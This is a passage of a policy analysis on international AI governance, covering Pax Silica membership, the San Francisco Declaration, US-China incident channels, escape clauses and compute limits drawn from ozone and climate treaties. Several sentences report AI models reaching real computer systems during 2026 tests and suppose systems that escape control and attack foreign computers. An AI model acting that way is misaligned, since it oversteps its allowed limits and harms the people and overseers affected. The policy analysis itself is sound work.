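| San Francisco Declaration | 10 in November 2026 | Prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology |

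Joining seems to require little of a government. Membership more than tripled in eight months, and the group does not appear to have published a formal admission test. Jacob Helberg, the American undersecretary of state in charge of the initiative, said it would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group," according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). He also described projects that came with it, including $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines. If joining requires little and may bring investment, even a government with no strong commitment to the group has reason to sign.

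India's case suggests the same. India joined only thirteen months after the Biden administration put it in the second tier for access to advanced chips, and sooner than Bhandari (2026) had expected in *India Signs the Pax Silica*. India's intentions may have changed in that time, but a change in Washington's view of India's usefulness is more likely.

The members as a whole also seem to have been chosen for their usefulness. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the State Department wants to organize "allied and trusted partners" around shared assets such as computing power, minerals and energy. Qatar and the UAE are monarchies that would fail a NATO-style test of democracy, but they have plenty of energy and investment money. This fits Duffield's warning that power and interests may explain a group's membership better than uncertainty about intentions does.

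The San Francisco Declaration is more selective. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. They agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared endeavor, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

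Signing still required little sacrifice, since the declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). If the working groups later ask members to give up profitable sales to China, agreeing will be much stronger evidence of commitment. The absence of the other Pax Silica members is weak evidence about their intentions, since Washington may not have invited them all.

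Even a more demanding version of this test would mostly show whether a government will side with the United States and guard its technology, and would reveal little about how much risk that government accepts in developing AI. The AI Opportunity Statement might even favor less cautious governments. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), it commits signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government that wanted strict safety rules would have found it harder to sign than one that saw no danger.

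*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The accusation is weak evidence that officials were alarmed, because Chinese state media would probably criticize such a group whether or not officials feared it. But Kydd's argument gives China some reason for concern, because Pax Silica has turned away few obvious candidates apart from America's rivals and has published no conditions that China could meet to join.

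Pax Silica has also done little so far to reduce the risk of accidents. In the best-documented failures of 2026, AI models from American companies reached real computer systems during tests, at least one of which was run by a British government institute. The United States and Britain are both founding members, so screening foreign governments for good intentions would not have prevented these failures. Meanwhile, China, the most important country outside the group, is still developing frontier AI.

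This is not a failure by the group's own standards, since its purpose is to protect technology and supplies. Selective membership makes sense for that purpose because one careless member could leak what the others are guarding. Whether it also slows China depends partly on countries outside the ten that signed the San Francisco Declaration, including the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips.

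The members could keep their chips and designs within the group and still exchange accident reports with Beijing. The alert system that Trump and Xi have agreed to set up could carry these reports without China joining Pax Silica.

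## Designing an agreement when the technology is the main unknown

If AI itself is the main unknown, an agreement has to help states learn about the technology, and its rules have to still make sense after states learn something surprising. Even governments that distrust each other can benefit from exchanging accident reports, because the reports describe what an AI system did, whatever its owner intended.

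Rational design predicts that states facing an uncertain world will give more work to a common body, make their rules more flexible, and keep more control over decisions for themselves.

### Three responses to an uncertain world

Research into whether people can control AI systems is useful to every state, and a common body can avoid the waste of each state repeating it. It can also give all its members the same evidence. Without that, governments may disagree about the rules even if they want the same thing.

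Flexibility helps an agreement survive a change in circumstances. A government that can't tell whether a limit will still suit it in three years is more likely to sign if it knows the limit can change. Adaptive flexibility, such as an escape clause, lets one state depart from the rules temporarily without changing them. Transformative flexibility changes the rules for everyone, for example through a review conference.

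States' wish for control conflicts with the idea of a common body. A state has reason to keep a veto if it cannot foresee what the body will discover or how other members will want to respond.

Koremenos and colleagues report how these predictions did in the case studies:

| When the state of the world is uncertain, states will | Studies that tested this | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give more tasks to a common body | 3 | Two support it, and one contradicts it with qualifications |
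| Make rules more flexible | 5 | All five support it |
| Keep more control over decisions | 2 | Both support it |

The evidence for a common body is less relevant to AI than it looks. One of the two favorable findings comes from Walter Mattli's study of companies that take their disputes to arbitration. These companies often come from different countries and are unsure which rules apply. A central institution settles that for them, which is very different from testing AI models in a laboratory.

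The exception is John Richards' study of postwar aviation. An airline association set fares, but every country had to agree to those on major routes. Richards concluded that states had substituted control for centralization. The United States and China might do the same with AI by creating a joint body and insisting on a veto over what it publishes.

The case for flexibility is the strongest of the three. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why most trade agreements let a country suspend its promises when it faces unexpected pressure at home. They argue that using such a clause must have some drawback for the country, or countries would use it all the time.

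Suppose a state values future cooperation under an agreement at 10. It would gain 2 by breaking the rules in a normal year and 15 in a rare emergency. If it breaks the rules without using an escape clause, the agreement ends.

| Penalty for using the escape clause | Normal year | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | Complies | Leaves for good |
| 0 | Suspends the rules | Suspends the rules, then returns |
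| 5 | Complies | Pays, suspends the rules, then returns |
| 12 | Complies | Leaves for good |

Any penalty between 2 and 10 keeps the agreement in force without making it meaningless. Negotiators would have to guess those two limits, and domestic pressure over AI is probably harder to predict than pressure over steel or wheat.

Escape clauses also suit trade better than AI because a country can remove a tariff once the emergency is over. A state that used an emergency to finish a banned training run would return to the agreement with a more powerful model. The penalty could include deleting the model, but other states would struggle to confirm that no copy survived. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear forces, had no such escape mechanism.

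Flexibility can also be a mistake when two sides are trading promises. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, who studied environmental agreements, found that states prefer exact and binding terms when each side's benefit depends on the other doing what it promised. If Washington relaxed its chip controls in return for inspections in China, neither government would want to leave the other much room for interpretation.

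### When ignorance helps agreement and when it hurts

States sometimes find it easier to agree on a rule when none of them knows who will gain from it. For example, a rule might give one of two states a gain of 10 and the other a loss of 4. If each thinks it is equally likely to win or lose, each expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so both sign. Once they know which state will lose, that state will refuse unless the winner pays it more than 4.

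Governments may find it easy to agree on a duty to report accidents because none of them knows whose AI system will escape next. But this uncertainty does not last, and one side may resolve it first. A government whose companies have told it about their unreleased models may already know whether a rule would favor it. Negotiators therefore have reason to settle who will share what, and who will pay, before evidence shows whom the rules would favor.

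Not knowing where the danger begins is much more harmful. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Each person in a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool was too small, everyone lost money to a "catastrophe". Players could propose targets and make pledges beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

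| What was uncertain | Chips needed to avoid catastrophe | Loss per player | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | Groups usually cooperated |
| The size of the loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | Groups usually cooperated |
| The threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | Cooperation collapsed |
| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | Cooperation collapsed |

The payoffs explain the collapse. When everyone knows the threshold is 150, a player whose chip would complete the pool saves €15 by giving it, but when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who gives the chip, plus the usual €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player keeps it, even though giving it would be worth €2 to the group.

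In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. They found that groups almost always failed when the range was wider than a certain width, and often succeeded when it was narrower. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip is worth its price to a selfish player only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

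The same problem could affect a limit on training compute. Proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and nobody knows whether the danger starts within that range. A government may see little reason to give up a valuable training run for a tiny reduction in the chance of crossing an unknown threshold. If the experiments are a guide, research that narrows the range from a factor of a thousand to a factor of a hundred might not change anyone's behavior. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did little to reduce cooperation in the experiments, so negotiators may not have to agree on its severity.

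The players also had no way to make an enforceable contract, which states might have. With one, they would have done best to contribute all 200 chips, even without knowing the threshold. Each would have paid €11, received €10 and avoided a €15 loss. States that can verify a limit and punish violations can therefore agree on a cautious limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins. They would still have to agree on how cautious to be. An AI system may also become dangerous gradually, or for reasons unrelated to compute.

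### How ozone rules followed the evidence

The ozone treaties are the best example of states making rules before the science was complete. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research but did not promise to cut any chemical. Two months later, scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then required industrialized countries to halve by the end of the century their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans.

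The Montreal Protocol had a procedure for changing its limits. Expert panels had to review the science at least every four years. If the parties could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change bound every party, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it. As the evidence against CFCs grew, governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialized countries forward to 1996.

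This procedure is a partial exception to the prediction about control. Governments gave up their veto over how fast to act on a known danger but kept their veto over which new dangers to regulate. Giving up the first may have been easier because few companies made CFCs and substitutes were being developed, whereas frontier AI has no comparable substitute.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out another difference. Ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential. Governments had time to begin with research alone in 1985, but two years of research without restrictions would be much riskier for AI.

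### How climate rules became a way out

The climate negotiations began in a similar way. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010) examined what governments said and proposed during the talks, because the treaty alone cannot show why they wanted flexible rules. The theory fit the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 well. Governments worried about how severe warming would be, where it would do most harm and what it would cost to prevent. They agreed on five-year commitment periods so that they could revise their targets. Every delegation that submitted a proposal wanted regular reviews based on the latest science.

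Kyoto also gave states what Thompson calls means flexibility, a choice of ways to meet the same target. A country could cut its own emissions, pay for cuts abroad, buy credits from other countries, or count the carbon its forests absorbed. This was a sensible response to uncertainty about which policies would be cheap.

After 1997, however, several governments sought more flexibility mainly to reduce their obligations. They had left many of the accounting rules unfinished, and they now knew more about what the targets would cost them. By 2001, generous allowances for forests and farmland had weakened the average target from 5.2% below 1990 levels to about 2%. Russia got its allowance nearly doubled, from 17.6 million to 33 million tons of carbon a year, after threatening not to ratify.

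Russia could do this because the treaty needed ratification by states that produced 55% of the industrialized countries' emissions. The United States, with 36%, had pulled out in March 2001. If Russia, with 17%, had also stayed out, the others could not have reached the threshold. The European Union had little leverage because everyone knew how badly it wanted the treaty.

Both periods had uncertainty and flexible rules, so anyone who looked only at the results might have concluded that the theory was right both times. Thompson also found that governments used uncertainty as a bargaining tool. Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for more time to gather information before negotiations began. The small island states, which had the most to fear from rising seas, replied that uncertainty did not justify endless study.

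An AI agreement could have the same problem. If negotiators set a limit on training runs but left exemptions for later, a state might demand one for "safety research" and then label its largest runs as safety research. The United States or China could make such demands more effectively than Russia did, since a limit without either of them would do little. Negotiators should agree on what counts as a training run before signing, and require published evidence for any later exemption.

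### Who studies AI together

Several bodies already do some of what the theory recommends. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish annual reports summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military uses. The panel addresses uncertainty about the state of the world, and its wide membership may help its findings gain acceptance in countries that distrust American or Chinese experts. But it depends largely on published research, and the most informative evidence about frontier AI is often private. The United States objected when the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026.

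A network of national AI institutes is closer to the technology. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024, with members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The institutes have run the same tests on the same models to see how much the results depend on the test's method or language. This is also uncertainty about the state of the world, and it matters in practice because a treaty that requires safety tests needs tests that produce the same results in different countries. China was not among the founders, so the network cannot on its own provide evidence that Washington and Beijing both accept.

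The two rivals, the United States and China, hold a separate dialogue on AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed in principle to hold talks on AI safety. They held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

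The two governments announced a more formal arrangement after Xi's visit to Washington that month. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. It also announced a channel for incidents but did not define "incident." The Chinese statement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), gives nearly the same terms, but it uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, although the White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence."

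The United States and China disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." A month later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards," according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

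Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide." The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

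The incident channel seems not to have been working by then. A Chinese report of the same speech, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), describes the channel as something the United States hoped to build with China. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or how an alert would be handled.

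It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit on November 19 would advance the dialogue. AsiaOne reports that he afterward counted the understanding on military decisions among the trip's major achievements, but it does not mention a session of the dialogue. The two governments may have held one quietly, or treated the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

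The table shows which unknown each arrangement could reduce.

| Arrangement | Main uncertainty it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | State of the world | Unreleased models and military uses |
| Network of AI institutes | State of the world | Whether China would accept the results |
| US-China exchange on testing | State of the world | Whether either side will share results as well as methods |
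| US-China incident channel | Behavior, and sometimes intentions | What counts as an incident, and what happens after an alert |

The incident channel could help states judge each other's intentions. If an AI system escapes and attacks foreign computers, the victim may think the attack was deliberate. A prompt warning could persuade the victim that it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same warning, so the warning needs supporting evidence, such as records of what the system did.

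The dialogue also lacks technical staff with authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if no agencies can evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process." An earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, had a related problem. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

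Tying the dialogue to trade adds another risk, because if the trade truce collapses, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce expires on January 10, 2027. A better arrangement would let the technical meetings continue during a trade dispute, when misunderstandings are more likely.

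### When to relax a limit

If states limit AI development, they will eventually have to decide when to loosen the limit. Finke looked at agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover what happens if one member wants to leave. Finke then graded several possible conditions for relaxing a cap on training compute.

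| Condition | How well it tracks the real danger | How easily states can verify it | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Developers may spend the waiting time preparing to expand |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage incidents to keep the limit in place |
| States create a single global AI project | Medium | High | A state that the project needs could block it |
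| Safety research and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Experts do not agree on what is enough |

Improved safety is the condition states care about, but it is hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. If a treaty had made passing the first test the condition for relaxing its limit, states would have relaxed it too early.

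Finke therefore recommends postponing the definition. The limit would apply from the start and last for five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The member states would have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

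Finke's plan borrows the two-stage approach of the ozone treaties, in which governments began with research in 1985 and added restrictions later. Under the plan, they would instead begin with restrictions and later add the conditions for lifting them. Seeing how safety research progresses under the limit could help the organization write better conditions.

A government that wanted to be rid of the limit could make the talks fail by rejecting every proposed condition, then refuse an extension and wait for the five years to run out. Renewing the limit automatically would prevent this, but it would let a state that was behind block any relaxation, and it might discourage governments from signing. Automatic renewal for one year at a time might be a tolerable compromise, because neither side could gain much by refusing to negotiate.

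Finke accepts that better training methods would erode a compute limit, so five years is also a long time to leave one unchanged. If each year's methods needed a third of the compute that the previous year's did, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ over five years to hold capabilities steady. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the lower limit in about four months. The organization would need to review the limit much more often, and be able to tighten it as well as relax it.

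The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. Finke wants members to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. But a member that already had large data centers could use the notice period to prepare a training run and begin it on the day it left. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

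### If rivals will not share honest evidence

All of these arrangements depend on evidence, and rivals have reasons to hide or distort it. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials value talks with China partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials believe this is the purpose, they will say as little as possible.

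This objection is strong, but a common body can be useful without relying on anyone's honesty. It can test models that anyone can download, including the leading Chinese ones, and publish the method so that doubters can repeat the test. A government that disputes the result has to show where the test went wrong. Governments can also exchange test methods without revealing how their own models performed. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two countries share AI research and establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

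The scientific body can also learn a lot from partly honest members if there are enough of them. Suppose each of five states has a 50% chance of discovering some serious danger and, if it does, a 40% chance of reporting it. Each state then has a 20% chance of reporting the danger. If the states' chances are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, compared with 50% for a single perfectly honest state. With two partly honest states it would be only 36%. This works only if others can check the report, because otherwise a state could gain from a false alarm. The benefit of having more members is also a reason to admit states without first judging their intentions.

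Unreleased models are the hardest case, since only their developers can test them without permission. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a way to learn about them, because METR could publish its conclusions while much of the evidence stayed private. Inspectors from an international body could similarly report whether a model passed a test without revealing how its developer built it. But Anthropic invited METR, an American nonprofit, and neither government would readily give the same access to inspectors it suspected of working for the other. Two national institutes could instead each run an agreed test on their own country's models and exchange the results, but each would have to trust the other's report.

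States could still exploit uncertainty about AI even if they had more evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was set up in 1988, and oil exporters still used scientific uncertainty to delay the Kyoto talks. An agreement can reduce the reward for delay by setting review dates in advance and stating what happens if the evidence is still unclear. If the default is to keep limits strict, a state that wants a looser limit would have to produce evidence that it is safe, and would gain nothing by withholding that evidence.

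### What a mixed design would combine

An agreement could use all three of the responses that the theory predicts, for different tasks:

- A scientific body open to every state that develops frontier AI, with the right to publish its findings without anyone's approval.
- A limit on training that is loose enough for states to verify and applies from the first day.
- A yearly review that could tighten or relax the limit by up to a factor of three without a new treaty.
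- A national veto over larger changes and over any new kind of restriction.
- A costly escape clause for emergencies, which would not permit training runs above the limit.
- A smaller group of trusted members for information too dangerous to share with everyone.

The yearly review follows the ozone model. When they signed, governments would know how far the limit could move in a year, so they would give up little control. A maximum yearly change of a factor of three would keep pace with better training methods if those improved at the rate assumed above. If they improved tenfold in a year, the maximum change would be too small, and states would need an emergency meeting.

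The United States would probably reject much of this at present. Kratsios's warning about global governance would apply to a body that could change an American limit without American consent. As a more modest first step, the existing dialogue could agree on what counts as an incident, name the people who will receive alerts, and choose one safety test for both countries to run on models that are already public. These steps would not require either government to slow down or reveal an unreleased model.

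States' intentions would still affect the details. An expansionist state would exploit every exemption and be the first to claim an emergency, so states that are very unsure of one another's intentions would want narrower escape clauses and stricter proof. But rigid rules would be more likely to fail if AI developed unexpectedly. Negotiators could ease this conflict by setting strict requirements for claiming an exception while allowing the limit itself to change with the evidence.
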